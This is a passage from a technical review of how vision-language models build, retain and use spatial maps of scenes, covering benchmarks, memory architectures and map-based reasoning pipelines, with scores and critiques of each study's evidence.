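In *Theory of Space*, asking the models to write a map before answering slightly lowered their scores. Zhang and colleagues infer an "externalization gap", meaning that the internal layout is richer or more accurate than the written one. This is plausible, but the model may instead have no internal layout and answer each question directly from the observations. An error in the written map would mislead it in that case too. The models also wrote good maps in the same format when the rooms were described in words, so most of the deficit with pictures must arise before they start writing.

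The most direct test compares the stated map with a map decoded from the same model's hidden states. Dan's study is the only one found for this report that does this. It applied the linear decoder described earlier to two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and used each map to judge the same 600 statements about the scenes.

| Source of the judgement | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
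| Map decoded from hidden states | 80.2% | 70.8% |
| Map drawn by the model | 31.5% | 38.1% |
| The model's own true-or-false answers | 61.8% | 63.3% |

The drawn maps kept only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true depth-to-width ratio, while the decoded maps kept almost all of it. A poor drawing is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the spatial information.

The comparison favors the decoder, however. The decoder learned from thousands of objects with known positions, so training would have removed any constant compression, whereas the models drew their maps without practice. The scoring also penalized flattened maps by counting a statement as wrong when the objects' positions on the map were too similar to determine the relation. This explains how the drawn maps could score below the 50% expected from guessing. A fairer comparison would fit the same kind of linear correction to the drawn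 maps, then check whether the drawn and decoded maps misplace the same objects, as they should if the drawn map is a written copy of the decoded one.

Dan's scenes were single pictures, and no study seems to have compared stated and decoded maps for a video of a room.

### The answer may not depend on the map

A model could draw a faithful map when asked and still answer other questions from the frames. Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests this, because Gemini's accuracy rose by 10 points when it wrote down the layout before answering. Writing the layout first should have changed little if Gemini had already been using it.

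Better maps go with better answers, which is the usual reply to doubts about whether models use the maps they draw. In *Theory of Space*, the correlation between map quality and score on the questions was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro when they explored with pictures, and 0.42 and 0.47 when they explored with descriptions. This makes the maps useful for diagnosis, which is all that Zhang and colleagues claim. The correlation doesn't show that the models use the maps to answer, because a cluttered scene or a poor choice of where to look would make both the map and the answers worse.

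Comparing individual answers is a stricter test. Dan found that the three leading models' answers agreed with their own maps on 70% to 75% of statements. The agreement almost disappeared on questions about whether an object would fit through a gap when its apparent size in the picture was misleading. On these questions, where agreement would have been most informative, the correlation between map and answer ranged from −0.18 to 0.23. Overall, the maps and answers were similarly biased towards apparent size in the picture, but the maps did not predict which of these questions a model would get wrong.

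The models could use a map once they had one. When Dan gave them their own maps back as text, their answers always matched those of a program reading the same map. Stretching the maps' depth by a fixed factor also removed some of the errors about gaps. Neither result shows that a model uses such a map when none is in the prompt. The editing test described earlier would show whether a model's answer depends on a map it has just written.

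### Choosing and marking a map

Some tests don't require the model to draw a map. *GST-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in August by a different team, uses videos that move through entire simulated indoor scenes. It has 2,762 questions, with an average of about two and a half minutes of video per question.

In one group of tasks, the model picks the explored scene from four overhead images. The easy version looks like a photograph with the ceiling removed. The medium version shows only the outlines of furniture and walls, and the hard version shows only the walls. In other tasks, the model matches a short clip to one of four paths or marks a position on an outline map. It marks either where an object from the video is or where a new picture was taken, which is always off the camera's path. Marks closer to the true position score higher.

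| Task | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Random | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the photographic view | 98.2 | 97.7 | 23.2 | 100 |
| Choose the outline map | 82.7 | 79.6 | 27.7 | 95 |
| Choose the plan with walls only | 52.3 | 43.3 | 24.7 | 85 |
| Choose the camera's path | 42.2 | 39.3 | 27.5 | 90 |
| Mark a named object | 43.7 | 43.2 | 14.2 | 89 |
| Mark where a new picture was taken | 37.5 | 22.3 | 16.5 | 84 |
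| Give the direction that picture faces | 16.9 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 85 |

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 42.7 across all 12 tasks, the highest of the 22 models tested without special training. People averaged 79.1, and random answers averaged 20.0. The human figures are approximate because they come from only 20 questions per task.

The high scores on the photographic views are weak evidence that a model knows the layout. Qwen3-VL-2B, a very small model, also got 88.9% of these views right but was at chance on the outline maps and the plans, so colours and recognisable furniture are probably enough to identify the photographic views. The plans with only walls are a better test, and on those Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly above chance but clearly below people.

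When asked for the direction of a named object that was out of view, Gemini 3 Pro scored 22.1 and GPT-5 scored 31.1. When the researchers removed the video and replaced the current view with one that showed the object, the scores rose to 61.2 and 65.6. An inability to see where things are in a picture therefore doesn't explain these two models' low scores. The open models in this comparison gained little or got worse, so they had trouble with single pictures too.

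Choosing a map still requires the model to understand maps, so low scores may partly reflect difficulty reading them. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on similar questions about other scenes raised its average from 25.9 to 53.5, above every other model. Its score for the direction of a new picture rose from 17.6 to 44.4, but its score on plans with walls rose only from 25.3 to 37.1. The training may have taught it to combine views, to relate views to maps, or both. *KilometerVision* uses a similar task for long walking tours, in which the model chooses among five routes drawn on a map.

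### Recognising a place from a new viewpoint

The Four Mountains Test, which doctors use to examine spatial memory in people with damage to the hippocampus, needs no map. A person studies a landscape and then has to pick it out from four pictures taken from another direction. The lighting and weather also change, so matching colours or textures doesn't help.

*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapted the test for models, using 100 computer-generated landscapes, most of them with objects marking four peaks. Each model answered 100 questions. The camera direction stayed the same in 20 of them and turned by 45 to 180 degrees in the other 80. Guessing scores 25%.

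| | Same direction | New direction |
|---|---|---|
| One human participant | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90% | 19% |

Only one person took part, so the human result can show that the task is possible but not how well people generally do. Larger open models were much better than smaller ones at recognising a landscape from the original direction, but no better after a turn. Averaged over all 16 models, accuracy was lowest at 135 degrees (15%) and rose to 23% at 180 degrees. If the models had been rotating a layout with errors that grew with the angle, the half turn should have been hardest. Frey suggests that they instead compare the picture with something like its mirror image, which works better for a half turn than for the angles in between.

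Frey also measured how different the wrong options were. For landscapes $i$ and $j$, with $K$ peaks at positions $p_{ik}$ and $p_{jk}$, the layout distance is

$$D(i,j)=\min_{\phi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left\lVert R(\phi)\,p_{ik}-p_{jk}\right\rVert$$

This is the average distance between matching peaks after rotating one layout by the angle $\phi$ that brings the two layouts closest together. In the main test, the most similar wrong option was typically 6.8 m from the correct layout. Replacing the wrong options with ones at least about 31 m away raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on the rotated questions from 39% to 85% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31% to 55%. None of the open models Frey tested this way improved significantly.

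Frey concludes that the two commercial models have an allocentric map that is too coarse for fine distinctions. The improvement shows that they can use layout across viewpoints, since only the wrong options changed. But a rough rule, such as noticing which peak stands apart from the others, could also succeed when the options differ greatly. The errors don't establish which explanation is right. A model with a coarse map should most often choose the wrong option whose layout is most similar to the correct one, yet the models chose the most similar option in 30% of errors, the middle one in 37% and the least similar in 33%. The human participant chose the most similar option in 10 of 14 errors.

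Asking the weaker models to picture a map did not fix their poor performance. When Frey told Qwen2.5-VL-32B to imagine the peaks from directly above, it answered 23.8% of the rotated questions correctly, compared with 17.5% under the usual instructions. Both figures are below chance.

Neither benchmark included GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so the newest models may do better. Unlike the clinical test, Frey's test showed the landscape and the four options together, so the models could look back at the original picture. Their failures after a turn therefore come from difficulty relating the two views rather than from forgetting the first.

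## What remains after the images are gone

Most tests of spatial memory, like Frey's landscape test, let a model look at the images again while it answers. To tell whether the model is remembering or just looking again, researchers have to remove the images before asking the question.

Retention, stability and revision are different properties of a memory. Retention is the share of correctly recorded positions that the model can still give later. Stability means the record of an unmoved object doesn't get worse. Revision means the record changes after the model sees the object in a new place. A record that never changes is perfectly stable but fails at revision, because it keeps a lamp in its old corner even after the model has seen the lamp somewhere else.

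### Removing the photographs

In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed images while models were still exploring. Their benchmark, ActSpace-Bench, places a model at one viewpoint in a real indoor scene and lets it move between photographs taken there, about 0.3 m or 45 degrees at a time, for up to 40 steps. The model has the questions from the start. Only the first photograph and the eight latest stay in its context. The software replaces each of the others with a line of text marking its removal, but keeps a written log of every movement and of the camera's position and heading.

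At the end of each episode, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 whether they knew where each object in the questions was. A model that said yes had to give the object's position relative to the starting point.

| | Objects | Position given | Median error | In the correct quarter of the floor plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra, photograph in context | 736 | 91.4% | 0.42 m | 83.1% |
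| Terra, photograph removed | 171 | 14.6% | 1.42 m | 52.0% |
| Terra, object never seen | 82 | 18.3% | 1.93 m | 60.0% |
| Haiku, photograph in context | 633 | 90.8% | 0.50 m | 77.6% |
| Haiku, photograph removed | 36 | 47.2% | 2.06 m | 35.3% |
| Haiku, object never seen | 320 | 29.7% | 2.39 m | 31.6% |

Both models located objects well while the photographs remained and badly after they were removed. Terra gave positions for slightly more of the objects it had never seen than of those whose photographs had been removed, perhaps by guessing from typical rooms or from a partial glimpse. Haiku gave more positions for removed objects than for unseen ones, but those positions were hardly more accurate. The error figures after removal are rough because they come from only about 25 objects for Terra and 17 for Haiku, which usually stopped exploring early and so had lost few photographs.

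Terra's score on the benchmark's questions fell in the same way, from 0.776 when the photographs it needed were in context to 0.258 when they were gone. Without the photographs, it declined to answer 71.1% of the questions but scored 0.893 on the rest, so it seldom gave a wrong answer from a faulty memory. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell far less, from 0.872 to 0.832.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two models didn't use the movement log to keep track of objects. The log records where the camera was but not what each photograph showed, so it would not have been enough on its own. Hidden states probably couldn't help either. The researchers called the commercial models through their makers' online interfaces, and removing a photograph changes the conversation sent with the next request. The model must then process the shortened conversation from the start, so no hidden states computed from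 the removed photograph should survive.

Anything a model still knew about a removed photograph must therefore have come from text, the remaining photographs or guessing. The instructions let models add a note of up to 300 characters to each reply. If those notes stayed in the conversation, Opus may have lost so little because it wrote down what it saw. That would be explicit memory, and Opus and Terra would differ mostly in their note-taking.

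Losing the earlier photographs also made some models' exploration look worse than it was. Terra scored 6.3 points higher when given all the photographs from a random 40-step walk than when it explored for itself, and Opus scored only 3.9 points lower. When Liu and colleagues kept only the first photograph and the last eight from the random walk, Terra scored 17.3 points higher with its own exploration than with the random walk, and Opus scored 12.3 points higher. Both models had chosen where to look better than chance, but they lost much of the benefit as the earlier photographs disappeared.

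### Context compared with a notepad

A model can drop objects from its map even when every image stays in the context. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) had models steer a simulated robot through 16 buildings of four to six rooms and then choose the safest room for people to gather in.

In one condition, a program kept the map as an external notepad. At each step, the model received the current image, the stored map and a record of its last three steps, and it could add, change or delete entries in the map. In the other condition, the model had no notepad, but all earlier images and replies stayed in context. Every ten steps and at the end, the researchers asked the model to write out its whole map. They did this in a copy of the conversation, which they then discarded so that the model couldn't copy its previous map.

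The repeated maps distinguish objects the model never wrote down from objects it wrote down and later lost. Let $W$ be the share of seen objects that appear correctly in at least one map, and $M$ the share that appear correctly in the last one. Retention is then

$$R=\frac{M}{W}$$

If a model sees 20 objects, places 12 of them correctly in some map and keeps 9 of those 12 in the last map, $W$ is 0.60, $M$ is 0.45 and retention is 75%. The model never recorded 40% of the objects correctly and lost another 15%. "Correctly" means the right kind of object in the right room. The study scores errors in metres separately.

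For the seven open models that ran in both conditions, the last map contained 56% of the seen objects with the notepad and 29% without it. Of the 27-point drop, 15 points came from objects the models never wrote down and 12 from objects they later dropped. Among the commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon barely changed (90% with the notepad and 88% without), and GPT-6 Sol fell from 64% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 77% to 43%. Without the notepad, it put only 55% of the objects it saw into any map and kept 76% of those.

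The full history was still in context when the models dropped these objects. Each request made them compile the list again from a longer history, so the retention score measures how reliably they rebuild a map, not how long they keep a stored one. La Malfa and colleagues also turned off written reasoning for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it low for Gemini 4 Argon, which probably made rebuilding the map harder.

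Retention was lower in larger buildings. In the schools, which averaged 262 square metres, the open models retained 65% of what they had written down, compared with 75% to 76% in the other types of building. The commercial models retained 78% in the schools and 87% to 92% in the other types.

The notepad preserved mistakes as well as correct entries, and nine of the ten models wrote more accurate maps without it. For example, 70% of Sonnet's entries were correct with the notepad, compared with 92% without it. Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol also stopped with rooms unexplored in 74% of episodes when they had the notepad, but in only 21% and 10% when they didn't. GPT-6 Sol saw much more of each building without the notepad, so its last map covered roughly 45% of all the objects there, compared with 38% with it.

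### Maps that change when the room does not

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang and colleagues had models map rooms step by step from pictures or written descriptions, also with the full history in context. Some of what looks like poor memory is poor exploration. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 on the spatial questions when given pictures collected by a simple scripted explorer, but 46.0 when it chose its own moves. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60.5 to 57.3. The script needed about nine steps, while GPT-5.2 took 17 and still missed things because it tended to go through each new door before it had finished looking around the room. With written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score fell from 90.4 to 72.0, so difficulty with pictures can't explain the drop.

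To measure stability, the researchers checked whether each object's error on the latest map was no larger than on the previous one. In the picture version, GPT-5.2 passed 56.4% of these checks for position and Gemini 3 Pro passed 62.0%. A model that drew every map from scratch, with new random errors each time, would pass about half, or somewhat more if some errors were tied. The positions were therefore not much more stable than repeated guesses of the same average quality. With written descriptions, both models passed only about 68%. The check is strict, since an object fails whether its error grows by one grid cell or by the width of the room.

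Zhang and colleagues conclude that models overwrite facts they had right. They cite GPT-5.2's position score, which was 72.4 when objects first came into view and 42.0 on the final map. These scores are not directly comparable. The first uses positions relative to the camera. For the second, the model must convert positions so they are relative to the starting point, and it also loses points for missing objects. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell much less, from 68.5 to 62.5. The stability checks are better evidence because they compare successive versions of the same map.

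In a further test, the researchers moved or turned four of the 12 objects after the models had explored once. The models then explored again, with the record of that first exploration still in context, and had to report what had changed.

| | GPT-5.2, descriptions | GPT-5.2, pictures | Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions | Gemini 3 Pro, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for identifying moved objects | 98.4 | 68.0 | 98.8 | 82.5 |
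| Score for identifying turned objects | 97.9 | 14.3 | 98.7 | 23.9 |
| Pull towards the old position | 12.5 | 34.7 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| Old facing direction kept | 5.5% | 68.9% | 7.9% | 51.1% |
| Steps taken after seeing the last changed object | 0.55 | 6.20 | 0.18 | 3.23 |

The pull towards the old position is the average of a score that Zhang and colleagues call belief inertia. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

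$$s=\cos\theta\;\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $b_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{new}}$ are the object's positions on the model's maps before and after the second exploration, and $\theta$ is the angle between the directions from the object's true new position to $b_{\text{new}}$ and to $b_{\text{old}}$. The scale $\sigma$ is the typical position error for objects that did not move. The score is therefore high when the model's remaining error points towards the old position and the model has hardly moved the object on its map.

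Suppose the model places a lamp at (0, 4), someone moves the lamp to (4, 4), and the model then places it at (1, 4). The error points directly toward the old position, so $\cos\theta$ is 1. With $\sigma=1$, the score is about 0.61, or 61 on the table's scale. An unbiased model would average about zero.

All the averages are positive, so the models tended to keep objects near their old positions. The comparison between pictures and descriptions is less certain, because some of the difference may come from the formula. Models make larger position errors with pictures, which increases $\sigma$, and with $\sigma=2$ the same lamp would score 0.88.

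The results for facing direction are weaker evidence that old records resist change, because both models' maps from pictures were already close to chance on this. A model that can't detect which way a chair faces may repeat its first guess. The results for moved objects are more convincing, especially for GPT-5.2, which explored for another six steps after the last changed object came into view and still missed many of the changes.

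### A warning from video generators

Some developers build a dedicated memory into the network so that information remains after the frames are gone. They usually support such a design with an ablation, which removes one part of the system and measures how far the score falls. *Echo-Memory* (King, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows why a better score may not mean better memory. It compares memory designs in video world models, which generate video from a starting picture, a text description and a series of camera movements. The comparison changes only the memory design and keeps the generator and training procedure the same.

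One test, replay, had the model generate video along a recorded camera path and compared the result with the real footage. In another, the camera turned 45 degrees away from a distinctive object and then back. A vision-language model then rated, from 0 to 100, whether the same object and scene had returned. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.96 with a person's.

With only the starting frame as context, the generator scored 10.0 decibels for pixel accuracy on replay and 12.3 on the return test. A compact spatial memory, which replaced old frames with a small set of scene tokens, raised the replay score to 13.6 but lowered the return score to 6.0. Twenty frames of ordinary context raised the return score to 58.6. A design that carries a running state from one block of video to the next had the best return score, 69.0, despite its lower replay quality.

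King and colleagues also found that changing how the generator read the spatial memory changed replay quality but didn't make returns more consistent. A module can therefore improve the output without retaining information about earlier scenes, and it can store information that the rest of the system doesn't use. The return score gives 70% of its weight to the object's presence and appearance, so it is a weaker test of whether the layout is preserved.

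For a multimodal language model, the equivalent of the return test is a question about an object that appears only in discarded frames. A higher score on an ordinary benchmark can't replace that test.

### Three memories built to last

JanusVLN, the robot navigation system of Zeng and colleagues, keeps one cache for meaning and one for geometry. VLM², from *Vision-Language Memory for Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025), combines a short-term and a longer-term memory. The system in *LongSpace* (Lang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores different kinds of information at different layers of the language model.

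| System | What it keeps | What it discards | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| JanusVLN | Keys and values for the first 8 and latest 48 frames | All frames in between | Depth maps and point clouds made from the geometry tokens |
| VLM² | Vectors for the latest 8 frames and a bank of 32 entries | The bank entry most similar to each new one | The 3D points that went in, but not the stored entries |
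| LongSpace | Selected keys and values, with their order in the video | Detail in low-scoring entries, which it averages in groups | A heat map of the frames used for an answer |

None of these memories is indexed by place. What they keep depends mainly on time or resemblance, so the only view of the kitchen can disappear.

**JanusVLN** keeps two caches. The one for meaning comes from the model's ordinary vision encoder, and the other comes from VGGT, a separate geometry encoder trained to reconstruct 3D points from images. With 32 frames in memory, caching cuts the time per new frame from 1,549 milliseconds to 149, and the robot performs slightly better. Each step moves the robot at most 25 cm, so the latest 48 frames cover at most about 12 m of walking.

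JanusVLN reached its goal in 52.8% of trials in unfamiliar buildings. Its success rate fell to 47.0% without the spatial memory, 45.5% without the semantic memory and 24.8% without either. But all four results for the version without spatial memory are identical to those for the version without the geometry encoder. The test seems to have removed the encoder altogether, so it doesn't show whether the model benefits from remembering geometry or from perceiving it better in the current frame.

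Changing the memory's length is a cleaner test. Success rose from 50.5% with 8 frames to 52.8% with 48, then slipped to 52.3% with 64. Dropping the first few frames from the 48-frame version lowered success to 51.0%. Older frames therefore help a little, but the robot does nearly as well with only 8 frames.

A person can use the depth maps and point clouds to check the geometry the encoder extracted. But a trained decoder produces them, and they don't show which parts of that geometry the language model uses to choose its next move.

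**VLM².** For each frame, VLM² combines visual tokens with estimated 3D positions and features from a geometry encoder. The result attends to both memories, and a learned gate decides how much to take from each. The combined vector $M_t$ then replaces the entry in the long-term bank that it most resembles:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\;\cos(M_t,E_i)$$

where $E_i$ is the $i$-th entry. This prevents twenty views of the same sofa from filling the bank. It could also erase one of two similar bedrooms, although the 3D positions should help to keep them apart.

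On five of the eight VSI-Bench tasks, the underlying model averaged 55.2 after fine-tuning. Adding the 3D information raised this by 8.6 points to 63.8, and adding both memory modules raised it by another 4.0 to 67.8, so most of the gain came from better perception. Enlarging the memory bank from 8 to 32 entries raised the full VSI-Bench average from 66.3 to 68.8, while doubling the short-term memory to 16 frames lowered it to 68.3.

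VLM²'s score also drops less on longer videos, from 71.0 on videos under a minute to 68.1 on those over two minutes. The score of VLM-3R, a similar model without these memories, fell from 67.1 to 60.0. The two models also differ in their 3D features, so the memory may not explain the whole gap. Liu and colleagues don't report a test restricted to objects in overwritten entries, which would be the closest match to the return test.

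LongSpace divides a video into chunks and stores keys and values from the language model's own layers. Some layers keep fine visual detail, some keep recent relations between objects, and others keep summaries of whole segments. LongSpace ranks possible entries by the size of their feature vectors, how much they differ from their neighbours, how recent they are, and whether they fall at regular intervals in the video. It keeps recent or high-scoring entries as they are and averages the rest in small groups.

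LongSpace receives the question only after it has stored the video. It then finds the segments whose summaries best match the question and adds their stored keys and values to the language model's cache. Since the full set of visual tokens is no longer in context, its answers about early segments have to rely on the stored entries. This makes LongSpace a better test of lasting memory than the other two systems.

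Lang and colleagues tested it on 4,073 questions about 445 videos of home tours, which average 21 minutes. It scored 49.2, compared with 45.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Without the long memory, it scored 36.1 from 32 evenly spaced frames and 37.7 from a window of recent frames. The gain over evenly spaced frames grew from 4.8 points on short videos to 15.1 on long ones. Much of the gain may come from access to more footage, since 32 frames from a 21-minute video amount to about one every 40 seconds. A version that treated all layers alike scored 41.8, which suggests the division between layers also matters.

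The other ablations are hard to interpret. Halving the amount the system reads from memory lowered the score to 35.9, doubling it gave 35.8, and removing the segment summaries gave 34.8. None of these scores is better than the score without long memory. Lang and colleagues conclude that organisation matters more than capacity, but the system may just be very sensitive to its settings, since reading more of its memory removed its entire advantage. The results for doubled reading and for a half-size memory are also identical in every category, which may be a reporting error.

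LongSpace's strengths are clearest on questions about time. It scored 52.5 on the order in which things appeared, compared with 37.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini was ahead on relative distance (49.9 to 45.0) and route planning (58.7 to 50.9). The heat map also emphasizes time. For a question about whether a pool table, a putting green or a poker table appeared first, it highlights the few relevant frames in an hour-long video. A person can use it to check whether the system retrieved the right evidence, but not to find where the tables stand in the house.

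## Giving the model a map as text and coordinates

Unlike LongSpace's heat map, a list of coordinates shows where the tables stand, and any language model can read it as text. Other programs can build the list from the video and put it in the prompt, or developers can train the model to write it before answering.

### From video to a written layout

In *Map2Thought*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a full pipeline that starts from the question. An object detector searches every tenth frame for the objects the question names, and the pipeline keeps the best frame for each object. It adds evenly spaced frames until it has 64, then runs a second detector on all of them to catch objects the first one missed.

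To find duplicate sightings of an object, a reconstruction network estimates the camera's pose and the 3D position of each pixel. The software can then tell which parts of one frame are also visible in another. To count chairs, for example, it starts with the most confident detection and discards any other that falls on the same surface. A segmentation program then follows each remaining object through the video to recover its full outline.

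The reconstruction still has arbitrary axes and an unreliable scale. The pipeline finds the floor, or a wall if that is clearer, and rotates the scene to align with it. It then rescales the scene to match a separate network's depth estimates in metres. *SpatialMem* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the scale more crudely, by assuming every ceiling is 2.5 m high. In a room with a 3 m ceiling, that makes every distance about 17% too short.

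Finally, the software writes one entry per object. In Map2Thought, an entry gives the object's cell on a grid, its centre in metres and the dimensions of a box around it.

### A direction question, from coordinates to answer

In the example room, the chair is at (0, 0), the table is at (3, 0) and the lamp is at (0, 4). Someone stands at the table and faces the lamp. Where is the chair?

The direction from the table to the lamp, scaled to length 1, is

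$$f=\frac{(0,4)-(3,0)}{5}=(-0.6,\;0.8)$$

Turning $f$ a quarter turn clockwise gives the observer's right-hand direction, (0.8, 0.6). Measured from the table, the chair is at (−3, 0). A rotation converts this position into the observer's frame:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{right}\\ \text{ahead}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\-0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-3\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-2.4\\1.8\end{pmatrix}$$

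The chair is 2.4 m to the left and 1.8 m ahead, so the answer is "front-left". Because the answer depends only on the signs of the two coordinates, the observer's heading could be wrong by up to about 37 degrees in either direction without changing it.

### MindCube

In 2025, few models could do the equivalent from photographs. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindCube, a benchmark of 21,154 questions about 976 groups of images. Each group shows one scene from a few viewpoints, and the questions focus on objects that the current view doesn't show. In an example from the conference version, *MindCube* (2026), the first photograph shows a plant, a tissue box and a bottle of hand sanitizer from left to right. The second was taken from the plant's end of the row, facing along it. To say which object is furthest from the second viewpoint,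 a model has to combine the two photographs.

The best of 17 models scored 47.6%, compared with 32.4% for guessing. GPT-5 scored 93.3% when the camera only turned on the spot, but 34.2% when the camera moved among the objects.

Wang, Yin and colleagues then tried to improve a small model's answers without training it. On a sample of 1,050 questions, the model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 37.8% from the photographs alone, 37.9% with one interpolated view added (a frame from between two of the photographs), and 37.8% with two. The researchers had expected smoother transitions to help, but an in-between frame reveals little about the layout that its neighbours don't, and the model still has to work out how the views fit together.

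Letting the model reason in words raised the score to 40.5%, a gain of 28 correct answers. The whole gain came from scenes where the camera circled the objects. Having the model write a map before reasoning added at most nine more, and fewer than 10% of those maps had every relation between objects right.

Supplying the true map lowered the score to 32.0%, about chance. Wang, Yin and colleagues conclude that a map helps little if the model receives it passively. However, the model received no photographs in this condition, which may explain part of the drop. When the model could reason before answering, it scored 41.4% with the same map, which is still poor because the map contains the answers.

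A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did far better in *Spatial Harness* (2026), reaching 98.25% on MindCube with true maps. The maps therefore contain enough information to answer the questions, but software may do part of the reasoning, because the system converts spatial information into a scene that a physics engine can run.

Training the small model helped much more than prompting it:

| What the model learned to write | After fine-tuning | After further reinforcement learning |
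|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 52.7% | – |
| Map, then answer | 54.3% | – |
| Reasoning, then answer | 55.4% | 59.1% |
| Map, then reasoning, then answer | 57.8% | 61.3% |

The score rose 23.5 points in total, from 37.8% to 61.3%, but training on answers alone accounts for 14.9 of those points. Adding the map to the reasoning raised the score by 2.4 points after fine-tuning and by 2.2 after reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good responses. Each of these two gains amounts to about 25 questions, so chance could explain part of it.

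A side experiment shows that learning to draw a correct map is not enough, and that the model also has to learn to use it. The main training maps listed the objects in random order. When the researchers used a fixed order instead, such as clockwise, the model that wrote only a map and an answer got every relation right in 89% of its maps, up from 46%, but its answer accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 54.4%. The model that also reasoned improved from 57.8% to 60.8%, and its lead over reasoning without a map grew to 7.2 points.

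### Three ways to divide the work

Later systems differ in whether the model or other programs build the map and do the geometry. *Video2Layout* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to do both. *Map2Thought* builds the map with other programs and has the model follow a set calculation for each type of question. *Allocentric Perceiver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves both jobs to other programs, so the model only has to interpret the result.

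| | Video2Layout | Map2Thought | Allocentric Perceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the map | The model | Detectors and 3D reconstruction | Detectors and 3D reconstruction |
| Form of the map | Boxes in metres, seen from above | Grid cells, and boxes in metres | Coordinates relative to a chosen object |
| Rotates to a new viewpoint | The model, in writing | The model, following set steps | A program |
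| Images available when answering | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trains the model | Yes | Yes | No |

**Video2Layout** trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. The first uses 12,000 examples from simulated homes, where exact coordinates are easy to obtain, along with some general questions. The second uses 8,000 questions about real scanned rooms. The model's maps use the first camera position as the origin.

Across five benchmarks, the original model averaged 42.0, free reasoning 43.2, the best grid map 46.0 and the metric map 49.3. Reinforcement learning on questions about real rooms, without the map-writing stage, reached only 44.0, so that training alone can't explain the metric map's score. But most of the metric map's lead over the best grid map comes from QVS-Bench, which the developers built in the same way as the training questions. The lead was 10.1 points there and averaged about 1.5 points on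 the other four benchmarks.

On QVS-Bench, the model answered 72% to 73% of direction questions correctly, compared with 62% to 63% for people. It did much worse than people on measurement, scoring 31.6 to their 59.2 on minimum distance. Turning a direction question into a calculation evidently helps, but the calculation can't correct inaccurate distances.

Huang, Xu and colleagues also scored the maps on simulated scenes, averaging the accuracy of object areas, distances and angles. The score fell from 64.3% to 50.0% as the average distance to the objects grew from 3 m to 15 m, and from 62.4% to 51.5% as the camera's total rotation grew from zero to 240 degrees. The maps were therefore least accurate in the videos where combining views matters most. As map accuracy rose from 56% to 64%, the minimum-distance score rose from 25.1 to 38.3, while the counting score hardly changed. This is consistent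 with the model using its maps to measure, though easier scenes could also improve both the maps and the answers.

The second stage of training rewards only a correct format and a correct answer, so it does not directly reward accurate maps. *OmniView-Space* (2026) adds a reward for giving objects the correct position and size in the map.

**Map2Thought** offers the clearest separation of the map from the training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the same model on a quarter of their data and tested them on VSI-Bench:

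| Map | Set calculation | Average | Absolute distance | Relative direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 54.0 | 41.7 | 47.4 |
| Grid only | No | 49.7 | 19.4 | 46.4 |
| Grid and metres | No | 54.0 | 41.9 | 45.9 |
| Grid and metres | Yes | 58.8 | 53.0 | 70.9 |
| True map | Yes | 73.7 | 81.3 | 86.1 |

Without the calculation, the full map did not improve performance, and the coarse grid made it worse. The direction score rose by 25 points when the calculation was included. This agrees with the MindCube result, although the model was different and the map came from other programs.

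The overall advantage disappears with more training data. On the full data set, Map2Thought averaged 61.0, while VLM-3R, the same kind of model without the map, averaged 60.9. Map2Thought's direction score stayed at about 70 whether it trained on a tenth of the data or all of it, probably because errors in the map limit it. VLM-3R's direction score rose from 47.0 to 52.5 with half the data and to 80.5 with all of it. Some of that jump may come from learning the benchmark's patterns, as *ReVSI* found other fine-tuned models do. Map2Thought still led on absolute distance, 55.0 to 49.4.

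**Allocentric Perceiver** responds to the finding that withholding the picture from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its accuracy by 14.8 points on questions asked from the camera's viewpoint, but raised it by 1.1 points on questions asked from another person's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous training captions, such as "The bag is to the left of the man", which could mean the viewer's left or the man's.

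Their program estimates each object's 3D position and makes the reference object the origin. To find which way the reference object faces, it uses a head-pose estimator for people and a vote over several prompts for other objects. It can also take the forward direction from a second object, like the lamp in the example above. It then rotates the coordinates to match that direction and gives the model the new coordinates, distances and sizes as text.

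The method raised average accuracy on allocentric questions by 8.3 to 11.0 points in four models without additional training. On questions about an object's own left side, InternVL2.5-38B's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 66.8%. The initial score was well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had been answering from the camera's viewpoint. Including the picture again in the final step changed average accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

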